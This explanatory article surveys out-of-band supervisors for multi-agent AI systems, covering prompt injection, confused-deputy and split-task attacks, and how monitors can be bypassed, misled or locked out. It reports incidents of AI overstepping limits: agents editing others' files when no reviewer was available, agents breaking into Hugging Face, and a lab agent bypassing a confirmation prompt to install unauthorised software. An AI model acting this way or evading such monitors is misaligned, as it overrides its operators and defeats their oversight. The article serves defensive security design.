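# Out-of-band oversight agents: separate supervisors that watch a population of AI agents and contain compromised ones

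## What a swarm of AI agents is and why a separate supervisor was proposed

An out-of-band oversight agent supervises a population of AI agents but does none of their work. It watches them over channels they do not control, and it can suspend or isolate an agent whose behaviour no longer serves the people running it. The term comes from *The Future of Agentic Security*, a paper the Coalition for Secure AI published in March 2026. The Coalition is an open project under the standards body OASIS, in which AI and security specialists from large companies write guidance on deploying AI safely. Similar ideas appeared earlier in telephone-switch software and in the multi-agent research of the 1990s.

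### Agents, swarms and the machinery around them

An agent here means a language model running in a software loop. The model reads a task and chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. The model acts through tools, which are functions that search a log, run a command, edit a file, send a message or make a payment. Ordinary software executes instructions a programmer fixed in advance, whereas an agent interprets its input and selects its own actions. *Agent Security RFI*, a reply to a US government request for information, points out that an organisation using agents therefore has to trust the system's judgment as well as its execution.

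An agent needs credentials to use a tool, meaning the keys and accounts that identify it to other systems and determine what it may do. Some agents borrow a user's credentials, and many have their own. An agent with read-only credentials for a code repository can read the code but not change it, and the repository enforces that limit whatever the model tries to do.

A swarm is a population of agents that exchange messages, files or tasks, whether or not anyone directs them. Most researchers call this a "multi-agent system". *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) defines it as a system whose agents exercise delegated authority over tools, share persistent memory and coordinate by communicating. An orchestrator is an agent that assigns the work of other agents and combines their results. Delegation between agents is now a default feature of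 the coding products Claude Code and Codex, as *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) notes. Once the work is split, no agent holds the full context.

The finance system that Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) built for their experiments in *HARP* has a typical structure. Seven specialist agents handle policy, customer service, risk, compliance, fraud, financial analysis and portfolios. A router sends each query to the relevant specialists. A request to transfer money must go through the policy, risk, fraud and compliance agents, and then a fixed rule approves or rejects it.

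Every design for watching such a system uses a gateway and telemetry. A gateway is a service that the agents' model calls, tool calls or messages must pass through, so they can be inspected or blocked in one place. Telemetry is the record of those messages and calls, and of events from the underlying computers, that a supervisor uses to judge what is happening.

Prompt injection is the attack that most worries designers. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, and it can treat data as instructions. Anyone who can write to a web page, email or log file that an agent will read can plant a sentence there for the agent to obey. An agent that obeys it is compromised. The term also covers any other agent whose behaviour no longer serves its operator, whether because of an attack, bad input, an error or the agent's own pursuit of another goal. The definition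 doesn't depend on the cause because a supervisor that must act within seconds will often not know it.

### The 2 a.m. incident

The Coalition for Secure AI builds its argument around a composite story of how advanced companies use agents. At 2 a.m. an alert reports an outage that no human has noticed. An on-call agent starts up, reads logs, dashboards and internal documentation, opens a channel in the chat program Slack, and looks up the on-call schedule, which lists both engineers and specialised agents. It traces the outage to a code change made hours earlier, then posts a message in plain English asking a second agent to write a fix. A third agent, which can search the company's documents and chats, finds the owner of the faulty code and adds that person to the channel. Ten minutes after the alert, the on-call engineer checks their phone and finds the cause identified and the second agent's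 fix waiting for approval as a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The engineer reads back through the channel, approves the change and deploys it.

Nothing goes wrong in the story, and the permissions look sensible. The on-call agent can only read production data. The coding agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment. It can propose a change but can't merge it, and a human makes the final decision.

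The engineer checked only a conversation. If an orchestrator had split the work across several channels, the main one would hold only a summary, and a compromised orchestrator could misreport to each agent what the others had found or what a human had approved. In a shorter companion piece, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) writes that "visibility is not control", since scrolling through a chat at 2 a.m. does not verify the code.

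### How a group can fail while every member passes

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a log line that the on-call agent reads. The agent cannot write code, but it can ask another agent that can, so its read-only credential in effect lets it write. Security engineers call this failure the confused deputy, in which a component with few privileges causes one with more to misuse its legitimate authority. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) traces the term to Hardy. Checking each agent separately does not reveal the attack, because the first agent is allowed to send chat messages and the second is meant to write code.

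*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a costlier version. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator hands the request to a finance agent without passing on the restriction that the job is read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can confirm who is calling, but it cannot tell that a stranger's email prompted the call. This is possible because the receiving agent treats a request from upstream as authorised, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes. That work also describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission launches a new agent that has it.

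A harmful task is even harder to catch when it is split into harmless pieces. The Coalition for Secure AI calls this a "semantic salami attack", after the fraud in which a thief steals amounts too small to notice. An agent distributes many innocuous subtasks among tools or other agents, and together they amount to an action that the rules would have blocked as a single request. The technique works even against a single agent. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes a destructive command spread over three turns of a conversation. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports Srivastav and Zhang's finding that breaking a harmful query into benign subtasks makes an attack more likely to succeed. When several agents are involved, the subtasks are also recorded in different logs.

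In the finance system of Rahman and colleagues, one agent might alter the account under review while a second lowers the risk rating and a third lowers the fraud score. Each change is small and plausible where it occurs. The researchers ran each query twice, once clean and once with a disturbance inserted, and divided the deviation over the whole run by the deviation in the targeted agents or channels. They call this ratio harm amplification. It was highest when they corrupted a single specialist. This may be partly because a single target tends to make the divisor small, but the result still matters for monitoring, because a monitor that covers only the corrupted agent misses most of the damage.

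AI agents can cause harm together even without an attacker. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave agents separate tasks in a shared code repository, where each agent could edit only the files it owned. An agent that needed a change to another agent's file had to ask a reviewer, who approved only changes that harmed no one. When the researchers made the reviewer unavailable, file owners began making changes that their peers needed, although the agents had no common reward and no instruction to help each other. Across four models, these favours occurred in 58.8% of runs on the researchers' own benchmark and in 95% of runs on a second benchmark built from realistic repositories. Some tasks on the first benchmark contained a trap, and in those tasks 43.7% of the completed favours damaged the work of an absent team, even though each change could have been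 made safely. All of these edits were within the editing agent's own permissions.

These rates are for agents whose proper route was blocked, and they would presumably be lower with a working reviewer. But review services sometimes go down, and human reviewers are slow. Agents also coordinated without permission on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

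Choudhury and colleagues also describe a rule that would prevent favours between agents without a separate supervisor: each agent may edit only the files its current task requires, even if it owns others. Although the rule restricts each agent individually, it closes a gap at the level of the group. But it also forbids harmless help, and it requires someone to list in advance what each task will touch. Such a list is hard to write for the on-call agent, whose task is to find out why a system is down. The rule can also miss the salami case, because every slice may fall within its agent's proper scope. To catch failures like these, somebody has to look at the records of several agents together. In its call for research, *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, the Cooperative AI Foundation similarly treats collusion and cascading failures as problems of the population, and says that oversight designed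 for individual agents may not scale to them.

### The proposal

The Coalition for Secure AI proposes "an out-of-band Oversight Agent (or Deterministic Supervisor) capability". It would have "no operational duties other than monitoring swarm semantic health", and the power to "instantly constrain or contain compromised agents". The coalition describes it as a governance function that would be spread over specialised agents and platform services, rather than a single program. The companion piece compares it to a security operations centre (the room where a company's analysts watch for intrusions) that runs at machine speed.

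The paper calls for giving the supervisor deep inspection rights over the software platform on which the agents run, the logs of their prompts, the text their models generate, in real time, the contents of their memory, and the data passing through the gateways. The supervisor would also have the right to suspend and contain every active non-human identity, meaning every account an agent uses. The paper acknowledges that these powers make the supervisor itself a very attractive target.

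The proposed infrastructure consists of a gateway in front of all calls to the underlying language models, high-capacity message queues, write-once storage whose records no one can alter, and an automated containment engine. These are meant to work together roughly as follows. As the agents deal with the outage, the gateway inspects a "high percentage" of their requests to the models and of the replies, and it can cut the connection before a tool runs. The proposal does not specify which requests may go uninspected. Each agent's prompts and memory stream continuously into the write-once storage. The supervisor joins the messages from all channels into a graph under a single incident number, so it can trace a request from the agent that first made it to the agent that acted on it. When the supervisor detects malicious intent with high confidence, it suspends the agent's access token, isolates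 its sandbox and removes it from the chat.

The paper proposes an architecture but describes no prototype and reports no detection rate, false alarm count or measurement of delay. It also doesn't define "semantic health", which the supervisor is meant to monitor. The term evidently refers to what the agents' messages mean and whether their working state is sound, as opposed to whether the programs are running. Yet the paper lists among its open problems verifying that an agent's internal state is uncorrupted, judging the intent of a request in plain language, and doing so fast enough to stop an action before it happens. The incident at 2 a.m. makes a good case for having something watch the whole swarm, but experiments are needed to show whether anything can do it well enough to be trusted to shut agents down.

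### Earlier supervisors

Programs that watch other programs are much older than language models. Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone equipment, divides a system into workers, which compute, and supervisors, which monitor the workers and restart them. Erlang's *Supervision Principles* sets out two strategies. The supervisor restarts only the worker that died if the workers are independent, but stops and restarts them all if they depend on each other. Supervisors can also watch other supervisors, forming a tree. Each supervisor has a limit on restarts within a given period. If it exceeds the limit, it shuts down everything beneath it and terminates, leaving the problem to the level above. This prevents a process from endlessly restarting and dying from the same cause.

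The division of labour is the one the Coalition wants, but what counts as a failure is very different. Armstrong (2003), one of Erlang's creators, explains that the system running a program has no built-in definition of an error, and that without a full specification, an error in practice means something that makes the program crash. An agent that has obeyed an injected instruction does not crash but keeps running normally. Restarting it may not help either, if it starts by reading the same log again.

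Hägg's sentinels, proposed in 1996, came closer to watching behaviour. Kumar and Cohen's *Towards a Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent System Architecture* describes them as agents outside the working group that listened to all broadcast messages and used timers to detect when an agent or a communication link had gone dead. A sentinel also copied other agents' models of the world, compared them with what those agents did, and acted to correct any inconsistency it found. Kumar and Cohen objected that reading all the traffic was unrealistic in systems with as many messages as theirs. A similar objection today is the cost of running one language model to read the output of many others. Gosmar and Dahl (2025) also use the name, proposing "Sentinel Agents" that inspect messages between language-model agents.

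Klein and Dellarocas (1999), in *Exception Handling in Agent Systems*, made monitoring a shared service, which they called a "coordination doctor". Their reason was an early form of the argument about swarms, that some problems are visible only in how agents interact. In a circular wait, for example, several agents stand idle because each needs something from another, though none of them is faulty. A workshop paper, *A Proposed Approach for Handling Exceptions in Multi-Agent Systems*, explains the mechanism. An agent joining the system registers a description of its normal behaviour. The service looks up how that kind of behaviour can go wrong and creates a sentinel for each possible failure, to watch for late tasks, exceeded resource limits or circular waits. When a sentinel raises an alarm, the service questions the agents concerned, works down a tree of about a hundred possible diagnoses,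 and picks a remedy from some three hundred strategies. It can reorder, add or cancel tasks and change the resources allotted to them.

This service depended on the agents' cooperation. It identified problems by questioning the agents and resolved them by having the agents change their own actions. Klein and Dellarocas could reasonably assume that an agent in difficulty would answer truthfully and follow instructions. A compromised agent may do neither, so a supervisor for a modern swarm needs evidence other than the agent's own account and a way to stop the agent without its cooperation.

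## What "out-of-band" means and how far the separation can go

The term "out-of-band" comes from telephone engineering. In the American long-distance network of the 1960s, exchanges controlled calls by sending tones down the same lines that carried voices, and a tone of 2,600 hertz marked a line as idle. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes how callers got free calls from pay phones by imitating the tone, in one case with a plastic whistle from a cereal box. AT&T could change the tones, make them more complicated or try to keep them secret. Each remedy blocked particular tricks, but anyone who could speak into a telephone could still send commands. The lasting fix was Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard that moved the commands to a separate channel. Whistling then had no effect because exchanges no longer accepted commands from the voice line. Engineers call the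 old arrangement in-band signalling and the new one out-of-band.

Schneier compares prompt injection to attacks on the old telephone network, as does CERT.at (2025), Austria's national computer emergency team. Someone who writes an email that a model will read can imitate the model's user, much as callers imitated the tone. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking from how a text sounds, even when a label around it names a different source. Schneier argues that the fix used in the telephone network will not work inside a language model, because people want the text a model reads to change what it does. Engineers have to build the separation around the model instead.

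A supervisor can have its own channel, but it still has to read the agents' messages as evidence, whereas a telephone switch can ignore the voices on its lines. Separation can prevent agents from choosing which messages reach the record, changing the record afterwards or altering the supervisor's rules, but the messages may still be false or misleading. If the supervisor is a language model, a message can also contain an instruction aimed at it.

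### The definition in network management

*Operational Security Requirements for Large Internet Service Provider (ISP) IP Network Infrastructure* (Jones, 2004) defines in-band management as managing a device through the connections that also carry customers' data. An administrator who logs in to a router through its internet-facing port is managing it in-band. Out-of-band management uses separate channels and interfaces, such as a serial cable or a network that carries no customer traffic.

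This separation comes in degrees. The US National Security Agency's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) ranks a physically separate management network as the most secure design. A virtual one, which shares cables with ordinary traffic but uses software to keep the two apart, is cheaper and less secure. *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advises operators to build a physically separate network and manage their devices only from there.

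The NSA also warns that if the two networks share a login or logging service, an attacker who takes over that service can cross from one network to the other. Designers of virtual separation often overlook this flaw. Many servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators control the machine even when it is off. CISA (2023) warned that operators often neglect to secure these controllers, and that a vulnerable one gives attackers another way in.

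In AI, a supervisor is out-of-band if it runs over channels, hosts and credentials that the watched agents can neither write to nor control. Some engineers add that the agents must not be able to read the channel either. Secrecy helps, because an agent that knows a payment limit can stay just below it, but it isn't required, because a supervisor can enforce a rule that everyone knows. The Coalition for Secure AI also uses "out-of-band" in an unrelated sense, for emergency fixes that an agent makes outside the normal release process. Such fixes are dangerous, and the Coalition wants to forbid them.

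### Evidence, decision and order

A supervisor collects telemetry, decides whether something is wrong and, if so, orders a stop. Agents may be able to interfere with any one of these steps but not the others.

*The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which gateways and message brokers attach security information to agents' requests, in fields the agents can neither see nor edit. In the demonstration, agents manage investment portfolios for several clients. An agent that asks for a client's holdings does not name the client. The gateway fills in the client based on the agent's credential, so a hijacked agent cannot ask for someone else's account. The infrastructure also adds a tracing header at each hop, which produces a record of the whole chain that no agent wrote or can falsify. The system's weak point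 is the evidence for it, and Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues work for Redpanda, the company that sells it.

Orders above a set value go to a human for approval. Akidau and colleagues claim that a compromised agent cannot avoid this by misreporting an order's value, because the check runs after the agent has finished. The rule and its enforcement are out-of-band, but the check uses the agent's own estimate of the value. An agent could therefore label a $90,000 purchase as $900 and skip the approval, unless the infrastructure recalculates the value from the order itself. Akidau and colleagues do not describe such a step.

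A supervisor's decisions can be open to manipulation even when its evidence and orders are protected. In one of its diagrams, the Coalition for Secure AI places the oversight function in the same chat channel as the agents and the on-call engineer, where it checks the intent of every message. The agents run neither the chat platform, which keeps the log, nor the company's identity system, which carries out suspensions. But an agent could still sway a supervisor that takes its input from that channel, for example by claiming that an engineer has already approved the next step.

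An order to stop may still depend on the agent's cooperation. Suppose a supervisor reads gateway logs on its own server and then posts "stop work" in the agents' channel. The agents can't reach its evidence or its decision, but the stop works only if the agent obeys. Klein and Dellarocas's coordination service had this limitation. Suspending the agent's access token avoids it, because the systems the agent calls then reject its requests, whatever the agent does.

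### What has to stay uncompromised

Designs also differ in how much an attacker must take over before the supervisor loses its evidence. The table orders them from weakest separation to strongest.

| Source of evidence | What must stay uncompromised | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer in the agents' conversation | The reviewer itself, against text written to mislead it | Anything outside that conversation |
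| A separate process on the agents' machine | The accounts and permissions that protect the process, and the software that reports to it | Actions the agents' software does not report |
| The kernel of the agents' machine | The kernel and the program that loads the monitor | What messages mean |
| A gateway on another machine | The gateway, the login service and the network rules that close other routes | Work on the agents' machine between calls |
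| A physical sensor | The sensor and a separately stored record of the intended work | Any misuse that looks like ordinary load |

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, collect their evidence in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to start a program or open a file. They use eBPF, a facility for running small, pre-checked programs inside the Linux kernel. Their system marks the agent's process and spreads the mark by four rules:

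- A marked process passes the mark to any process it starts.
- It also passes the mark to any file it writes.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

In symbols, τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t)). The row of ones and zeros τ shows which processes and files are marked, and C records the source and destination of the latest operation. Each step marks the destination if the source was already marked.

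In the test, an agent ran a script that wrote a temporary file and then renamed it. A monitoring script with no connection to the agent later read the renamed file. Langfuse, a tool that stores traces sent by the agent's own software, could not track the file once it left that software. Agent-Warden tracked it in all 120 runs, across two versions of the system and two machines, and slowed a heavy workload by 0.2 to 3.5%. Cui and colleagues had designed the task to produce this chain, so the perfect score shows that the tracking is repeatable but does not measure how often it would detect an attacker looking for gaps. The system does not follow data through pipes, network connections or memory-mapped files. It also marks too many processes, because a parent process becomes marked even if it never uses its child's output. Agent-Warden records activity but does not block it, and an attacker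 who controls the kernel can hide activity from it.

A gateway on another machine survives that attack, so it ranks higher here even though it observes less. It works only if agents cannot bypass it. In the Redpanda system, the gateway keeps the keys to the language models, so an agent cannot call a model directly. Akidau and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to trust the gateways, the message broker, the identity provider, the store of transcripts, the administrators and the correctness of the policies. They demonstrate the design but report no attacks against it. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that agents may also send data through chat channels or direct network connections. It therefore asks for kernel-level telemetry as well as proxies, since each can catch activity that the other misses.

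*ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected its evidence from outside the computer. Processors and memory chips give off faint radio waves whose pattern varies with the task, so compressing a log file produces a different pattern from analysing a database. The researchers placed two radio receivers about 2 centimetres from a laptop and recorded it performing 16 ordinary agent tasks and 22 attack tasks. Their software cut each recording into overlapping half-second windows, reduced each window to 320 measurements and corrected for temperature. A classifier labelled each window as background, normal or attack, and the combined labels gave a verdict on the recording. An attacker with full control of the operating system can forge every log on the machine but cannot alter what an outside receiver has recorded.

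In the main test of 11,800 recordings, ClawGuard caught all 1,650 attacks and raised false alarms on 1.16% of the normal recordings, or about 118. The area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, was 0.9945. These figures overstate how well the method works. Gan and colleagues found that one of their two radio bands partly reflected the power-management software that changes the processor's speed. An attacker who controls the operating system can change that software's settings and so alter part of the signal.

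They then chose two new bands by measurement and recorded again. This time the system classified 88.3% of recordings correctly and caught 90.3% of attacks, but it also flagged 30% of the background recordings. The new set contained only attacks and an idle machine, so it did not test whether the system can tell an attack from ordinary agent work, which a user would need to know.

The sensor also reveals little about what the agent is doing. When Gan and colleagues used a classifier to identify which of the 16 ordinary tasks was running, it scored 0.146 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A laptop does the same work to send a report to a thief as to a client, so a changed address would probably leave no trace in the radio signal. The tests relied on the laptop's own event records to locate the task in each recording, whereas a real deployment would need a trusted schedule stored elsewhere. The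 equipment costs about $1,500, needs recalibrating for other machines, and produces a verdict but takes no action. ClawGuard would be useful for checking whether a machine's logs are true, but it could not supervise a swarm by itself.

### Four places to put a supervisor

Where a supervisor sits relative to the agents' messages is a separate question from how far it is outside their control. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish four placements. A sidecar runs next to a single agent, on the same machine. A proxy is a gateway that all messages pass through. A continuous listener receives a copy of every message but intercepts none, and a hybrid combines the other placements.

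| Placement | Delay | View | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidecar | Low, but on every message | One agent | Yes, for that agent |
| Proxy | Higher, and a possible bottleneck | All traffic that passes through it | Yes, before delivery |
| Continuous listener | Almost none | The whole shared conversation | None before delivery |
| Hybrid | Moderate | One agent and the whole conversation | Yes, where a proxy or sidecar stands |

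Most of the delay comes from the method of inspection. Gosmar and Dahl cite a measurement of 7.2 milliseconds for the protocol's share of each handoff between agents. In their tests on a laptop, rule checks took less than 0.1 milliseconds per message, while inspection by a language model took an average of 5.6 seconds with one model and 9.5 with another. The slower model caught 84% of the attacks. A proxy that used it would add more than three minutes to an exchange of twenty messages. Running the most reliable rules first helps only a little, since they settled 89 of 1,000 test messages and left the rest to the model. Faster hardware would shorten the wait, but the test did not measure by how much.

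A listener avoids this wait because the agents' conversation continues while it reads. However, its alert comes seconds after delivery, so the receiving agent may already have acted. The sidecar can block in time, but it runs on the same machine as the agent it watches, so an agent that takes over the machine also controls the sidecar.

### Whether a supervisor can be out-of-band and inline

The Coalition for Secure AI wants its supervisor to be out-of-band and its gateway to inspect model calls inline, meaning as they pass. These requirements can be compatible, because in network engineering "out-of-band" describes the separate channel through which administrators set the rules. The devices they control through that channel, such as routers and firewalls, still carry customer traffic.

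Being off the message path is therefore different from being outside the agents' control. A gateway is on the path, but the agents do not control it if they cannot change its rules, obtain its keys or go around it. A listener that joins the agents' chat as another participant is off the path, since messages arrive whether or not it has read them, but the agents can address it, flood it with text or move to a channel it has not joined. A supervisor is out-of-band if it is outside the agents' control, wherever it sits on or off the path, so the Coalition's two demands are compatible. Its position determines how much delay it adds and whether it can block messages.

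A language model in the gateway is still exposed, because it reads the agents' text and may follow instructions in it. The old telephone network had the same weakness. A rule that counts trades isn't affected by wording, so it seems safer to give the gateway fixed rules and have a model off the path read the text and send orders to the gateway through a separate interface. The model's verdict will often come too late to stop the message it judged. For the few actions that can't be undone, such as some payments, the gateway can hold the call until the verdict arrives.

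The proposal's stop order has a less obvious weak point. The supervisor suspends an agent's token through the company's identity system, which also issues the agents' credentials. The NSA warns about this kind of shared service. The Coalition asks for the supervisor's logs and configuration to be kept in isolated environments, but not for a separate login service. If the supervisor logs in through the shared identity system, an attacker who takes control of that system could lock the supervisor out before it suspends any agents.

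## Why the supervisor should have no operational duties

A supervisor whose channels are safe from the agents can still have a reason to leave a bad agent running. If it must also get an outage fixed, suspending the agent writing the fix delays its own work. The Coalition for Secure AI rules out this conflict by giving the supervisor no duties other than monitoring. Its paper doesn't argue for this condition, but the condition closely resembles an old rule in accounting.

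### Separation of duties

Accountants split a payment into steps done by different people. One clerk prepares the voucher for a supplier's bill and another issues the cheque, so a false payment takes two dishonest clerks. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, published by the US government's auditor, the GAO, lists this practice, called segregation of duties, among the controls that agencies should design.

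Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, brought such commercial practices into computer security. They argued that businesses care more about whether their records are correct than about keeping them secret, which was the focus of most discussion at the time. According to *Commercial Security*, they considered separation of function an important safeguard.

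The US standards institute NIST includes the rule in its catalogue of security controls. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, the rule is meant to make it harder for people to abuse legitimate privileges without an accomplice. Organisations should give business functions and support functions to different people, and those who administer access control should not also administer audits.

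The rule has a loose form and a strict one. The loose form lets a clerk prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, but not do both for the same payment. The strict form bars anyone who prepares vouchers from issuing cheques at all. The Coalition applies the loose form to code, so an agent may not approve its own change or influence the approval. It models this on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. It asks for the strict form for the supervisor, which should have no operational duties.

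An operational duty is responsibility for a result the swarm exists to produce, such as a repaired service or a paid invoice. Assigning, correcting or speeding up the work that produces such a result also counts.

### Roles that resemble a supervisor

Many agent frameworks call the orchestrator a "supervisor", but a supervisor in the Coalition's sense assigns no work. An orchestrator is responsible for the result of the work it assigns. If it drops an agent, it has to find a replacement or finish late, so it has a reason to accept doubtful output. The orchestrator is one of the agents that a separate supervisor most needs to watch.

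A guardrail is a filter or instruction that stops a single agent from accepting harmful requests or giving harmful replies. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) calls such controls "pointwise" because they govern how one model responds to one input. Like the supervisor, a guardrail has no operational duties, but it would let through a salami attack, which splits a harmful action into steps that each look harmless.

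A quality checker tests whether the work is right. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Guard, which verifies facts at key steps in the agent framework AWorld. A compromised agent could pass such a check by giving the correct answer while also sending the customer list to a stranger.

An auditor examines the records after the work is over, for example to trace a failed task to the agent that caused it. It can be as independent as a supervisor and has more time, but it comes too late to contain anything.

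### The borderline case of SupervisorAgent

Lin and colleagues' SupervisorAgent is harder to classify. It watches the agents' messages, tool results and memory retrievals, and leaves the main task to them. A simple filter that uses no language model activates it when a tool reports an error, an agent repeats itself, or a tool returns a very long result. SupervisorAgent then reads the overall task, the agent's own task and a trace of the agent's recent actions. To diagnose waste across the whole system, it also reads every other agent's trace.

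It can approve what the agent is doing, add a hint to what the agent reads, replace a tool's result with a corrected or shortened version, or call another agent to check a fact. It cannot suspend an agent or revoke a credential.

The researchers added SupervisorAgent to Smolagent, another agent framework, and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Average use fell by 29.7%, from about 528,000 to 371,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per task, while accuracy stayed at 50.9%. The saving accounts for SupervisorAgent's own tokens, about 15% of the total. SupervisorAgent added less than a minute and a half per task.

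Shortening long results produced much of the saving, which fell to 16% when the researchers switched that function off. Without error correction, accuracy fell to 47.9%. But shortening can remove information an agent needs. Accuracy on MBPP, a set of programming problems, fell from 85.7% to 84.4%, and the score on the reading test DROP fell from 81.1 to 79.8. Lin and colleagues attribute such losses to excessive compression.

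They also compared SupervisorAgent with Guard on 30 GAIA tasks that used especially many tokens. AWorld solved 7 of them alone, 9 with Guard and 11 with SupervisorAgent, which used 37% fewer tokens than Guard. The sample is small, but the comparison shows that the two systems are alternatives for the same job.

SupervisorAgent therefore has operational duties despite its name. It is meant to get tasks done more cheaply, and Lin and colleagues judged it by accuracy and cost but did not test it against compromised agents. It would also be a poor judge of some failures, because it rewrites what the agents read and might have caused the mistake it was assessing. A planted instruction that survived the rewriting would reach the agent in SupervisorAgent's words, which would make the source harder to trace.

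### Testing the argument for separation

The argument for giving the supervisor no operational duties is that such a supervisor has no deadline or score to protect, takes in less untrusted material, needs fewer permissions, and can see the whole swarm.

Giving the supervisor no operational tasks removes one conflict of interest, but someone still judges its performance. A company that loses money whenever its agents stop will probably adjust the supervisor until it rarely stops them. A supervisor rated on the number of attacks it catches would be biased toward stopping agents too often. If training taught the underlying language model to finish jobs and please users, it may keep those habits even when its prompt gives it no job. Separation of duties works on clerks partly because the second clerk is a different person with a career to lose, whereas two copies of one model differ only in their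 instructions and in what they have read.

A supervisor that judges the meaning of agents' messages does handle untrusted material. It doesn't browse the web or open customers' email, but the messages it reads carry whatever the agents picked up there. *Agent Security RFI* warns that a compromised agent can pass hostile input to another agent or leave it in shared memory. The Coalition's supervisor would read the prompts and memory of every agent, so it would probably encounter more planted instructions than any single worker.

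A supervisor with no operational duties never receives a legitimate request from the agents it watches. It can therefore treat all their messages as evidence and return only a verdict in a fixed format, whereas a worker has to obey some messages and ignore others. The supervisor's model may still follow an instruction it was supposed to judge, but the surrounding software can discard any output that is not a valid verdict. This check doesn't help if an attacker persuades the model to return "safe".

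A supervisor needs fewer kinds of permission, since it has no reason to edit code or pay invoices, but the ones it needs are dangerous. The Coalition compares the supervisor to Ring 0, the most privileged level of a computer's processor. A better reason for separation comes from another rule in the NIST catalogue, which requires people with access to security functions to use an ordinary account for other work. This limits exposure while they are using their privileged account. Likewise, a process that reads support tickets and runs code should not also hold the credential that suspends agents. A second account is enough for a person, but an agent would also need a separate process and memory, because text from its other work could otherwise carry over into the privileged role.

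The Coalition's design fits poorly with NIST's advice to separate access control from audit, because its supervisor can suspend accounts and is also the central hub for the records. Write-once storage prevents the supervisor from altering the evidence, but someone else still has to review its suspensions.

How much of the swarm a supervisor can see depends on its access to records and has little to do with whether it has operational duties. SupervisorAgent has duties and can read every agent's trace, while a supervisor without duties sees only one channel if that is all it is connected to. Having no duties does leave more room in the supervisor's context, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once, but a busy swarm could fill that too.

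A supervisor without operational duties still has operational power. If it suspends the on-call agent during an outage, the outage may last longer. The supervisor could be allowed only to stop actions, not to choose what happens instead, but this distinction weakens as it stops more of them. A supervisor that rejects three of four possible repairs has in effect chosen the fourth. It therefore needs limits on its power to suspend agents as well as a ban on assigning work.

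### When the supervisor runs on the same model

Bisconti and colleagues warn that a supervisor built on the same kind of model as the agents can inherit their biases or join the same feedback loops. Separating duties does not prevent this. A false claim that convinces the agents may convince the supervisor for the same reason, and more supervisors of the same kind may also accept it. Bisconti and colleagues recommend varied evidence, several independent ways of observing the agents, and separate authority for different supervisors. Their argument is theoretical, and they report no experiment.

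The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives a related warning, based on events in 2026, that misalignment arising while agents work might be correlated across instances. During the attack on Hugging Face, some OpenAI agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. This is only indirect evidence about supervisors, because those agents were taking part in the attack. But a supervisor running on the same model and reading the same messages could plausibly have found the same reason persuasive.

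Experiments with SupervisorAgent suggest that supervision can still be useful when the supervisor and the agents share a model. On five benchmarks other than GAIA, Lin and colleagues ran both on Qwen3-32B. Scores rose on three and fell on two. The largest gain was on AIME, a mathematics competition, where accuracy rose from 30% to 36.7%, or two more problems out of thirty. A second copy of the model can help when a program has crashed, because the filter detects the error without relying on a model's judgment. The filter would not detect a falsehood that both copies accept. How much a different model would help depends on how often the two models make the same mistake.

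### A case with a different model

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a University of Cincinnati epidemiology laboratory that used six agents. The primary agent handled daily operations and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The oversight agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a separate context and read raw data instead of the primary agent's summaries.

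The laboratory head showed both agents a social-media thread about a software tool. The primary agent recommended installing it immediately. The oversight agent objected that nobody had examined its security or shown a need for it. The laboratory head agreed to wait, and the oversight agent told the primary agent to stand down.

Six hours later, the laboratory head forwarded a thread about the same tool to the primary agent for discussion. The agent presented the tool as the answer to that day's technical problems. The laboratory head replied "continué", meaning "go on", and the agent took this as approval to install the tool. When a confirmation prompt interrupted the installation, the agent added an option to skip it. The command installed 107 unauthorised components and overwrote the registry that listed the laboratory's own 17. The agent then installed a package for the whole machine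 and tried an administrator command, which failed because the agent lacked the rights. Twelve minutes after forwarding the thread, the laboratory head noticed and told the agent to stop.

The oversight agent could not have intervened in time. It ran only when the laboratory head opened a session, and no software enforced its order to stand down. In a routine review 18 hours after the incident, it found and removed the machine-wide package. It missed the 107 components and the damaged registry, which a forensic review found on the third day. Cuadros and Maiga describe the detection as independent, but the primary agent also told the oversight agent about the attempted installation in the eighteenth hour, and that message may have prompted the discovery.

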